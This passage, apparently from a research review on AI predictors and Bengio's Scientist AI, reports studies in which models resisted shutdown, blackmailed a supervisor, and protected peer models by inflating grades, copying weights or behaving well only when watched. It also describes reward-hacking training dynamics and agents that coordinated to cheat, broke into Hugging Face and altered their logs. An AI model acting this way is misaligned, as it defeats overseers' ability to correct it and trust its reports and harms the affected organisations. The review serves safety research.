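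The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities, which real forecasters won't. The method still worked in some simulations where the forecasters disagreed slightly, but they were two variants of one model, so this is weak evidence about forecasters with really different information. The options also have to be specific, because a forecast of how much a diner would enjoy each restaurant can still influence what the diner orders there.

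### Chosen by results or fitted to the past

These results apply to a forecaster that chooses its answers by the score they will get after people have reacted to them. Developers can produce a forecaster in two quite different ways, although people who debate predictors often treat this kind as the normal case.

In the first, they select it by how accurate its answers turned out to be. Suppose a company tries two versions of the bank forecaster in similar towns. One always answers 10% and the other always answers 98%. After a year their average errors are about 0.09 and 0.02, so the company keeps the second. The company has selected the version that causes bank runs, even though neither version contains a plan to cause them.

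In the second, they fit the model to past data, adjusting it until its answers match what happened to banks in, say, the last 50 years. The model's answers can't change those records. Skewing an answer to frighten depositors could only increase the error, so the training doesn't reward the model for steering anyone.

A model of the second kind can still cause a bank run. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider a model that learns to match its forecasts to its beliefs, which take into account the forecast's own effect. If its forecasts settle, the final one matches its beliefs, but which forecast it reaches depends on where it started. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, suppose developers repeatedly replace the forecast with the true probability that the last forecast produced. A starting forecast of 59% gradually falls to 10%, while one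 of 61% rises to 90%.

That does not help the depositors, but it matters for control. Unlike a system that was maximising its score, a model that drifted to 90% has no reason to resist when someone resets it to 10%.

Developers can easily slip from the second method into the first, for example by fitting every model to past data but then releasing whichever version did best last year. Treutlein and Hudson point out that an automatic search for better training methods could have the same effect, and Hudson adds that competition between companies could too. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore rules out choosing between versions based on the errors they make after release.

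### Could fitting the past still produce a planner?

Some people argue that it could, because planning helps prediction:

1. Hard forecasts require decisions about what to compute, such as which evidence to examine and when to stop.
2. Training favours models that make these decisions in whatever way most reduces their error.
3. A capable enough model will know that people read its answers and react to them.
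4. It may then choose its answers, too, in whatever way most reduces its error.

On past data, such a planner would give the same answers as an ordinary forecaster, so a good training record wouldn't distinguish the two.

The first three steps are plausible. Critics object to the fourth, because deciding what to compute doesn't require any preference about events outside the computer. They also point out that training changes a model gradually. Clumsy planners would come before a perfect one, and they would sometimes mistake a training question for a real one and give a slanted answer. Those answers would be less accurate, so training would weaken the tendency. Training could instead teach the model to recognise training questions better, but dropping the planning looks like the easier correction.

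A perfect training record is also compatible with endless other behaviours after training, such as outputting only pictures of paperclips. Fitting the data gives no more reason to expect a planner than to expect that. Supporters of the argument can answer that planning, unlike paperclip pictures, is useful during training. So the disagreement is about whether a model that learned to plan its computations would also plan events.

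Bengio and colleagues make the related reply that if no part of training rewards a model for the effects of its answers, training doesn't directly favour models that steer events. This is a good answer to the claim that accuracy itself pushes a predictor towards steering. It doesn't rule out an inner optimiser that arises by accident. For that, they need a separate argument that dangerous predictors are rare.

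The reply is also weaker for some designs. Hudson notes that a model may search through possible answers and pick the one with the best expected score. If that search accounts for how readers will react, the model is choosing between outcomes, regardless of its training data.

### Predicting a world where nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, a fix meant to work even if the oracle would manipulate its users. On a small share of questions, chosen at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. On all other questions, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

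So the oracle can earn reward only for unread answers. Suppose the chance of a run is 10% if the newspaper prints no forecast. A hidden forecast of 98% leaves that chance unchanged, so its expected squared error is 0.88² + 0.09, or about 0.86. A hidden forecast of 10% has an expected squared error of 0.09. The oracle has no information about which answers the machine will hide, so it does best by always giving 10%.

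This is what people need from a warning, because a useful forecast of a fire describes what would happen if nobody acted, so that somebody can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point and describes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the model the oracle uses for planning, so no real answer has to be withheld from users.

For other purposes the forecast can be badly off. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6, the network correctly predicts 6 for the world where nobody reads the forecast. But investors do read it, so the company makes 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero only on forecasts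 that nobody read.

The design has other costs:

- The network learns only from hidden answers. If the machine hides 1 in 100, developers need 100 questions for every lesson.
- People can ask only questions that an automatic system can check. To ask whether a treatment works, doctors must be willing to test it even when they never see the answer.
- The answers become less relevant as people rely on them more. If a hospital plans its staffing around the oracle, a day without a forecast is a day of improvisation, and predictions about such a day say little about a normal one.

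It can also fail completely if the machine hides an answer and the newspaper asks a second oracle the same question. The first oracle is then predicting what happens when people read the second one's forecast. If it predicts that this forecast will be 98%, its own best answer is also 98%, and the second oracle can choose its answer by predicting the first's in the same way. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that people must not ask again after the machine hides an answer.

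The oracle must also optimize only for the current question, or it could use one answer to make later questions easier. It must be unable to tamper with the automatic scoring, and nobody may read an unfinished answer before the oracle shuts down. Bengio and colleagues avoid hidden answers. If several forecasts would each come true if issued, they use ordinary code to choose between them by written criteria that people can audit.

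Hiding answers changes what reward the oracle can get. But if training has left it pursuing something other than its reward, it could still use the answers people read for that purpose.

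## Language models: trained to predict text, observed pursuing goals

Language models start out as predictors fitted to text that people have already written. This makes them the largest test so far of whether a system stays without goals if nobody gives it any. The test is imperfect because developers train the models again, based on the results they produce, before releasing them.

### Two stages of training

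Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes both stages of training. In the first, called pretraining, the model learns to imitate text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the word that came next in the text more likely.

Training a model to predict text can still introduce goals. Bengio points out that the people who wrote the text were pursuing goals, so the patterns the model learns reflect those goals. To continue a story in which a robot begs its owner not to unplug it, a good predictor has to write what such a robot would say. It can do so without preferring any outcome, just as an actor can plead for mercy without being in danger. But once someone connects the model to tools, it may also take the actions such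 a robot would take.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and the training algorithm makes behaviour that scored well more likely. Developers use it to improve reasoning on problems with checkable answers, to teach models to act through software tools, and to make them behave in ways that human raters approve of. Because this stage reinforces behaviour according to its results, it can reward a model for influencing what happens.

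Training can also reward cheating. Suppose that in 99% of attempts a model uses an honest method that works half the time, and in the other 1% it finds a way to cheat that always gets full marks. If each round of training scales how often the model uses each method in proportion to that method's success rate, the odds of cheating double every round. They start at 1 to 99. After seven rounds the model cheats more often than not, and after ten the odds are about 10 to 1.

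IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which researchers used reinforcement learning on several kinds of model, including base models, which had only been pretrained. Cheating arose spontaneously in almost every case. Sometimes a model found a way to cheat by chance, got a reward for it and then used it more and more.

Training models to persuade produced a similar result. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for how far they shifted someone's beliefs, and misbehaviour such as deception increased substantially because the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion. When the researchers combined a reward that did with guidance on strategy and a better starting model, the models could become both better behaved and more persuasive.

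Punishing a model's bad behaviour may not prevent it. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that developers can only penalise the lies they notice, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. The same training could teach a model not to lie or only to avoid getting caught.

### The coin at the end of the level

A trained system can pursue something other than what earned it reward, as an experiment with the video game CoinRun shows. In the game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent earned reward only for reaching the coin, which was worth 10 points, and it became good at doing so.

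When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent often missed it and carried on to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the rule people intended. AIXI faces the same kind of ambiguity about its reward, but would run an experiment to resolve it.

In this kind of generalisation failure, the agent keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal. The failure is easy to fix in CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that if the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent later collected coins wherever they were. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that let an agent recover the intended goal by continuing to learn in the changed levels, without receiving any reward there. The first fix works because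 the researchers knew which feature to vary, but nobody has a list of the features that happened to occur together in a language model's training.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes a more worrying possibility. Training searches for weights that score well, and it might produce a model that runs its own search, choosing among possible actions by an internal standard that the designers never specified. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimiser, also known as an inner optimiser. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for reproducing but produced people who can make plans and use contraception to avoid having children.

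The agent in the coin test may only have learned to run right and jump over things, so the test doesn't show that it contained an inner optimiser. One way to check would be to add a wall that forces the character to go left before it can go right. An agent that searched for routes to the right-hand end would find the detour, while one with only the habit would get stuck.

CoinRun also says nothing about pure prediction, because the agent learned from reward throughout.

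### Insecure code and bad advice

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises a surprising result that Jan Betley and colleagues got from training without any reward. They fine-tuned finished models, training them a little further on a small set of examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws. The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also began giving toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

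*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that later researchers got similar effects by fine-tuning on medical or legal advice instead of code.

In the control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples framed as educational. So the flaws in the code can't be the whole cause. The educational examples implied an assistant that helps a student, while the original ones implied an assistant that quietly harms its user. A model that had learned to predict the harmful assistant would plausibly predict its answers to other questions too.

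An attempt to use this idea as a remedy failed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies models that become broadly misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in their reward. Researchers first trained the models on invented documents meant to make them treat such exploits as acceptable, and even useful, when openly reported. The training didn't prevent the misalignment. This is only weak evidence against the idea that implied character matters, because the models may not have absorbed the new belief deeply, as the title suggests.

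In emergent misalignment, a model's behaviour changes across many subjects, but a model can give vicious answers without pursuing a goal. To get evidence about goals, researchers have had to put models in situations where they could act.

### Models that kept working

Russell's coffee robot can't finish its task if someone switches it off. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, put 13 leading models in a similar situation. Thorstad (2026) describes the design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Each model worked through a list of maths problems and, partway through, received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

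An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction also included a statement that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Telling it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced this to 2%.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test, designed to find the cause. Its main subject was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version:

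| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow it | 84% |
| Advance instruction that it takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in answers early, so the 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's figures. The last three versions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. No failures in 1,000 runs means the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but only for that wording in that test. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well, even when DeepMind tried them in its own setup.

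DeepMind concludes that the models were unsure which of two instructions mattered more. The last row of the table is the best evidence for this, because a model that valued its own survival would have as much reason to resist after the task as during it. Palisade's researchers also think a push to complete the task explains much of the resistance.

People disagree about how reassuring this is. In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one reader argues that the models did exactly what Omohundro's argument predicts, because staying on was useful for their task. The reader's concern is that a model that reaches this conclusion anew for each task is dangerous even if it has no lasting goal of survival. One of DeepMind's researchers replies that if a model takes its goals from its instructions, people can also put limits in the instructions. In the toy model that Russell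 and LeCun argued over, the maths task corresponds to the coffee and the shutdown instruction to LeCun's penalty.

Thorstad adds that the only harm from shutdown would have been interrupting some maths, and that nearly all the persistent resistance came from one model out of 13. These are fair reasons not to infer that future models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, but they are less reassuring about today's models, because a company could deploy the one that resisted most.

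A conflict with the task can't explain every result. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose the affair. Most of the models Anthropic tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the model replacing them had the same priorities. In their written reasoning, they sometimes called self-preservation critical. At other times they argued that losing the current model would be bad for the company or questioned whether the new system could be trusted. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes. The scenario also resembles the setup of a thriller, and a system trained to continue text might well continue it as one.

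### Models that protected other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether models would protect another AI system. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were given ordinary office tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done properly. In one task, described in Toback's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026), a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. In others, the model being tested graded the other model's work, and a low grade meant the other model would be shut down.

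All eight models sometimes protected the other model by inflating its grades, interfering with its shutdown, copying its weights elsewhere or behaving well only when they appeared to be observed. Rates reached 99% in some conditions. Protection was more common when the records showed a history of good cooperation, but it also occurred when the history was bad. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompts never mentioned protecting anyone.

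A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five models and confirmed the direction of the effect, though not always its size. As a control, it replaced the threatened AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, it found no significant difference between the protection given to people and to AI systems, so the behaviour is probably not caused by loyalty to other AI systems.

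Misunderstanding is also an unlikely cause of the misbehavior, judging by some of the models' written reasoning. In 99% of the transcripts where it misbehaved, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, noted the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 sometimes refused the task openly on ethical grounds. An open refusal also interferes with human control, but the person in charge at least knows about it.

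### The Hugging Face incident

All these scenarios were invented, but in July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026) reports that over one week 1,206 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board. They coordinated to cheat on their tasks, and 700 of them broke into Hugging Face to look for useful information. The agents also tried to alter the logs of what they had done.

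On these figures, about 500 of the agents took no part in the break-in, so Santos Paulo goes too far in writing that they "would stop at nothing". But people had only given the agents tasks to solve, and nobody had told any of them to attack Hugging Face. The incident therefore fits a strong drive to score well and is little evidence of a drive to survive.

### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four explanations for such behaviour, and more than one may be true of the same model.

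| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned drive:** training left the model pursuing an outcome of its own | The behaviour persists across tasks and under clear instructions | Models blackmailed with no assigned goal, but let a shutdown happen once their task was done |
| **Imitated character:** the model continues the text as a certain kind of person or machine would | The behaviour depends on the character that the text implies | Educational framing prevented emergent misalignment; models protected people as much as AI systems |
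| **Unclear instructions:** the model can't tell which request matters more | Clearer wording removes the behaviour | True of shutdown for most models; a poor fit for Kimi K2.5's reasoning about its peers |
| **Artefact of the test:** the scenario itself invites the behaviour | The behaviour is rare in real work | Gemini's reasoning often treated the shutdown message as a puzzle; the Hugging Face break-in was real |

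The second explanation comes from a broader view of language models, which Murray Shanahan and colleagues set out in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). On this view, a chatbot is a predictor playing a part, and words such as "I want to keep running" belong to the part. Suppose a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits every earlier answer. It never had one object in mind, and it could likewise express a wish to survive without having one.

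A model that is only imitating a character can still do harm. If the character would copy files to another server and the model has access to that server, it may copy them. Whether the behavior comes from an imitated character or a learned drive matters mostly for how to fix it. Developers could try to change an imitated character by changing the text, but a learned drive might appear in any role the model plays.

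DeepMind's transcripts supported the fourth explanation. In 89% of the cases where developers had told Gemini in advance to allow shutdown and it still didn't comply, its reasoning suggested that the message might be part of the real challenge. A team member compares this to an escape room player who is told that taking the key will end the game early and assumes the warning is another puzzle.

Several experiments would help to separate the explanations:

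- Interrupt the task without shutting the model down, for example by cancelling it. Equal resistance would point to the task, and greater resistance to shutdown would point to survival.
- Train two otherwise identical models, one of them on text without stories about machines that resist people. If only the other model resists shutdown, it is probably imitating those stories.
- Give a model a goal by fine-tuning instead of by instruction, as one commenter on DeepMind's post suggests, and see whether it still obeys an instruction that conflicts with that goal.
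- Repeat the tests in real work, where nothing suggests a puzzle.

Behaviour alone may not show whether a language model has goals. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which steers a small model towards accepting shutdown without training new goals into it, stresses that a model's choice to stay on doesn't demonstrate a motive for doing so.

### Which stage of training is responsible?

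A trait that a model learns from text can carry over to new situations. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on single replies that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving, and tested them in 36 interactive scenarios, of up to eight turns each, about shutdown, replacement and similar threats. The models argued for their own survival there too. One conversation scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although the model only argued and neither refused nor deceived anyone. But the researchers had written the trait into the training examples, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary text would produce it.

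The replication of Potter's study measured four kinds of protective misbehaviour in one small model, OLMo-3-7B, at successive stages of its later training. Their rates added up to 16.3 percentage points after training on example answers, 17.5 after training on people's preferences and 15.1 in the finished version. So the tendency was there before any reinforcement learning, and later training mostly changed its form. Copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0, so a developer who checked only for copied weights would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

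By contrast, an earlier study by Ethan Perez and colleagues (2023) found that language models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown when answering questionnaires. Questionnaire answers are weaker evidence than actions, but these came from more than one small model.

None of these studies shows a model pursuing an outcome straight after pretraining. The base version of OLMo couldn't use tools, so it couldn't have shown any of the four behaviours, and Betley's models had already had further training. The studies therefore don't refute the claim that a pure predictor can remain without goals. But they do show that training a system to predict *people* is a poor way to get one that behaves as if it had no goals.

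### Bengio's diagnosis

Bengio thinks language models acquire implicit goals through imitation, and that reinforcement learning then makes them select actions that achieve goals. After training, he writes, the system keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. He says that "seek" and "try" are shorthand for this behavior and imply nothing about consciousness.

Bengio uses this account to explain several kinds of misbehaviour. Models flatter people because raters prefer to hear what they already believe. Self-preservation is an instrumental goal, which human writing about survival may reinforce. Agents with overlapping goals have reason to coordinate, as in the Hugging Face incident. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that achieve their goals, so Bengio recommends predicting future agents' behaviour by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. He expects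 the misbehaviour to become more severe unless developers change how they train the most advanced models, and he proposes training a predictor to have no goals instead.

CoinRun is a problem for the middle of this argument. The agent would have gone for the coin if it had behaved as if it were pursuing what training had rewarded, but it did not. To predict what a rational goal-seeker will do, we need to know its goal, and training leaves many possible goals open. Bengio can reply that survival helps with nearly all of them. But Thorstad, like Pinker, points out that a system may have many goals at once, and respect for what people want could be one of them. GPT-5 behaved much like this when it kept working despite a shutdown warning but stopped once someone told it to allow the shutdown.

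The forecast also has mixed support. In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion weights, larger models generally protected their peers less, though not at every step. Asking for more reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In questionnaires by Perez and colleagues, however, larger models expressed a stronger wish to preserve their goals. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, by a writer who is fairly optimistic about alignment and puzzled by how often current models cheat and hack, says this behavior still doesn't look like scheming for power.

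These findings are evidence against the idea that more intelligence automatically brings more misbehaviour. They are weaker evidence against Bengio's warning, because he is forecasting how severe misbehaviour will be, which also depends on what a model is able to do. A model that inflates a colleague's grade causes a small problem even if it does so every time, while a single break-in like the one agents carried out at Hugging Face can cause a much larger one.

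## Scientist AI: a predictor trained to have no goals

In 2025, Bengio proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, a system that builds theories to explain its data and uses them to answer questions. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched a Montreal nonprofit called LawZero that June, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build a safer alternative to today's leading models.

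LawZero announced a formal safety case for the design on 2 July 2026, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. The safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argues that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system and proves a theorem that supports part of the argument.

The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might return 0.05. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, describes the aim as replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

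### One claim, from text to answer

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, use the example of a company that says its product is safe. Suppose the company sells a sleeping pill and says it doesn't damage the liver. The numbers below are invented, but the steps come from the Scientist AI design.

A language model trained on a company's claim that its sleeping pill does not damage the liver learns to produce similar claims. Scientist AI would first rewrite the claim as "Company X stated on 3 March 2026 that its sleeping pill does not damage the liver", which is true even if the pill is dangerous. Whether the pill damages the liver remains an open hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting contextualisation. Only direct measurements, the results of running code and proven statements enter the data as plain facts.

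It is hard to separate measurements from claims. A blood test is a measurement, but developers usually get the result from a report that somebody wrote, and that person may have made it up. The software is supposed to treat most sources as claims, but Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve without giving a finished algorithm.

**Weighing the evidence.** Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, the probability you get by starting with an initial estimate and updating it correctly on all the data. Suppose a company says its pill is safe, and the initial probability that it is safe is 80%. A company with a safe pill would certainly say so, but a company with a harmful one would say so 90% of the time, so the statement raises the probability only to 82%. If the data also include blood test results from a trial that are ten times as likely if the pill damages the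 liver as if it is safe, the probability of safety falls to 31%.

A model that imitates what people write could do much worse. If nine in ten articles repeated the company's claim, the model would call the pill safe nine times in ten.

Like the Predictor, AIXI weighs hypotheses in this way and starts by favouring simple ones. But AIXI uses the result to choose actions that bring it reward, while the Predictor only reports the result.

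Nobody can calculate the exact posterior, because that would mean considering every possible hypothesis. A second trained component, the Explainer, therefore proposes a few relevant ones. If the data record that someone made a claim, one of the hypotheses must be that the claim is true. This trains the Predictor to assess facts that nobody has measured.

In the pill example, the Explainer might also propose that the patients with bad results were taking another drug that harms the liver. Suppose the Predictor gives this hypothesis a probability of 20%. If it is true, the blood tests are not evidence about the pill, so the probability that the pill is safe returns to 82%. If it is false, that probability is 18%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 82% + 0.8 × 18%, or 31%. The user can see the hypothesis as well as the final number, so a doctor who knows that the patients took no other drugs can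 correct the answer. The Predictor can also answer immediately, without the Explainer, but such answers are more likely to contradict one another.

Ordinary code, called the Scaffold, decides whether to release an answer to the user or withhold it. The designers list harmful outcomes in advance, and the Predictor estimates how likely these are if the Scaffold releases the answer and if it doesn't. Suppose one listed outcome is a wave of seizures among people who stop taking sleeping pills too suddenly. If releasing the answer raises the chance of this from 0.10% to 0.11%, the odds rise by about a tenth. If the threshold for withholding is a rise of, say, a half, the user gets the answer.

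In LawZero's example of a query that fails, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work, and a 30% chance that telling the user so would cause a harm on the list. If the chance of harm without that answer were 1%, answering would raise the odds of harm about 42-fold, so the Scaffold returns "noprediction".

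A threshold on odds can give strange results. A rise from 40% to 50% multiplies the odds by 1.5, and so does a rise from 1 in a billion to 1.5 in a billion, although the first rise is far more serious. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false when a doctor urgently needs to know whether two drugs are dangerous together.

### Training without regard to consequences

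Rewarding accuracy can favour a forecast that causes the bank run it predicts, so Bengio and colleagues require training to be "consequence-invariant". Training must never reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens when people receive its answers. Training can only compare those answers with a fixed set of data. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, and developers can add the effects they observe to the data for the next model, but they can't use those effects to choose between versions of the current one.

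They also express the rule as a mathematical symmetry, using the example of a counter that moves one place left or right at each step. If a forecast gives a move to the right a probability between 25% and 75%, publishing it makes that the actual probability. A Predictor could therefore push the counter towards 5, while remaining accurate, by forecasting 75% whenever the counter is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above.

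Nothing in the Predictor's starting assumptions distinguishes left from right. So if it assigns a 75% probability to a move right when the counter is at 3, it should assign 75% to a move *left* at −3. The Predictor that steers towards 5 fails this test because it assigns 75% to a move right in both places. But a Predictor that steers towards 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

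A more serious limitation is that the formal requirement applies to the training process. Training must not favour a Predictor that steers towards 5 over one that steers towards −5, but it could in principle produce either. Nearly all Predictors that steered towards random outcomes might still benefit from avoiding shutdown, by Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals. The case for safety therefore also depends on showing that steering of any kind is rare.

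### Answers that influence events

The Predictor treats releasing an answer as an action and can estimate its consequences. If someone publishes the 31% figure for the pill, sales may fall next month. But publication doesn't change what the pill does to the liver, so the figure remains correct.

When several forecasts would each come true, as with the bank run, the Scaffold can use its written criteria to choose the one with less risk of harm. When no forecast would come true, the design allows it to publish the one with the smallest error. In the earlier Covid-19 example, if cases are otherwise certain to rise, that forecast is 50%, which is still wrong by 50 percentage points. Separate forecasts for each policy would be more useful.

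### The 2026 theorem

Even if training has no reason to favour dangerous Predictors, it might produce one by accident. The theorem limits the chance of this:

**chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell**

A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the probability of a listed harm by more than a limit the designers choose, compared with using a system that never answers. The increase covers everything the Predictor does while in use. The probabilities come from the ideal Bayesian posterior, so "dangerous" means dangerous given the available data.

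**R_shell** measures how common dangerous Predictors are before training. The networks that training could start from fall into bands of nearly equal loss, where loss measures how far a network's answers differ from the ideal posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band.

**C_bad** is an upper limit on how much training can multiply those fractions, across all bands and stages of training. For example, if 1 in a billion networks in a band is dangerous at the start, and 1 in a million of the trained networks that land in that band is dangerous, training has multiplied the fraction by 1,000, so C_bad must be at least 1,000.

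If R_shell is 1 in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most 1 in a million. If C_bad is a billion, the bound is 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

The proof uses the fact that, in every band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall fraction is an average across the bands, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell either. The bound holds at every step of training, which is useful because real training always stops before the network matches the ideal posterior.

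So the theorem is true, but it is reassuring only if both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 healthy users before the chatbot could severely harm them all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure only gives a sense of scale.

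They argue that C_bad is small because training receives no signal about harm. Training could concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if they happened to share a feature that training responds to, such as how steeply the loss changes around them.

Nobody can calculate either factor directly. Almost no untrained network predicts well, so researchers can't estimate the dangerous fraction in the low-loss bands by drawing networks at random. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching those bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would show that R_shell is large, but R_shell could still be large if the search found none.

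### An illustration: 40 errors with one cause

These figures are not from the paper, but they illustrate why independence matters so much. Suppose a disaster happens only if the guardrail underestimates the risk of each of 40 particular messages, and it has a 50% chance of making each error.

| How the errors arise | Chance of all 40 |
|---|---|
| Independently | (1/2)⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹² |
| From one shared cause, present in half of Predictors | 1/2 |
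| From one shared cause, present in 1 Predictor in 1,000 | About 1/1,000 |

An individual error is equally likely in the first two rows. The shared cause might be a tendency to judge any message in medical language as safe. If so, a disaster that needed 400 errors would be as likely as one that needed 40.

Errors in neural networks often share causes. When Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, the models also began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Bengio and colleagues could reply that those models had learned to imitate characters, which contextualisation should prevent. They also require training to include many questions about safety. A broad tendency to underestimate harm would then increase the loss, so a well-trained Predictor probably wouldn't have it.

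This is a good reply, but the simple bound doesn't take it into account. R_shell is the largest dangerous fraction in any band, so a single bad band of poorly trained networks could make the bound useless. An appendix to the paper gives a finer bound that weights each band by how often training lands there.

The appendix also proves that dangerous Predictors are extremely rare in one idealised case. For example, a Predictor's errors on 10,000 questions can be represented as an arrow in 10,000-dimensional space. The loss determines the arrow's length, and every direction is equally likely. In this example, the Predictor is dangerous only if at least half of its squared error falls on 40 particular questions, which would get 0.4% of it on average. By the appendix's formula, the chance of that is less than 10⁻⁴⁴⁹⁴.

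But the errors left after training don't point in random directions, and they tend to be larger on questions that training rarely covers. Bengio and colleagues concede that harmful errors could stop being rare if they hardly affect the loss.

### What is proved and what is argued

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior treats equally likely futures alike | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if training can't multiply the dangerous fraction in any band by more than C_bad |
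| Confident errors become rare with enough training | Proved, if the Predictor converges to the posterior |
| The Predictor does converge to the posterior | Assumed |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare if errors point in random directions | Proved |
| R_shell and C_bad are small for real networks | Argued |
| The Predictor understands a plain statement as a claim about the world | Argued |
| With the ideal posterior, the guardrail keeps the total risk low enough | Assumed, and developers must check it for each use |

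The last row matters because the guardrail checks one answer at a time. Suppose it allows each answer to raise the odds of harm by up to 10%. If 100 answers each raised the odds by the full 10% and the effects compounded, the odds would rise about 13,800-fold, even though every answer passed the check. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

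They also offer a simpler result that doesn't depend on C_bad or R_shell, for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so it becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. However, the result doesn't guarantee safety at any particular point before then.

### What the safety case leaves out

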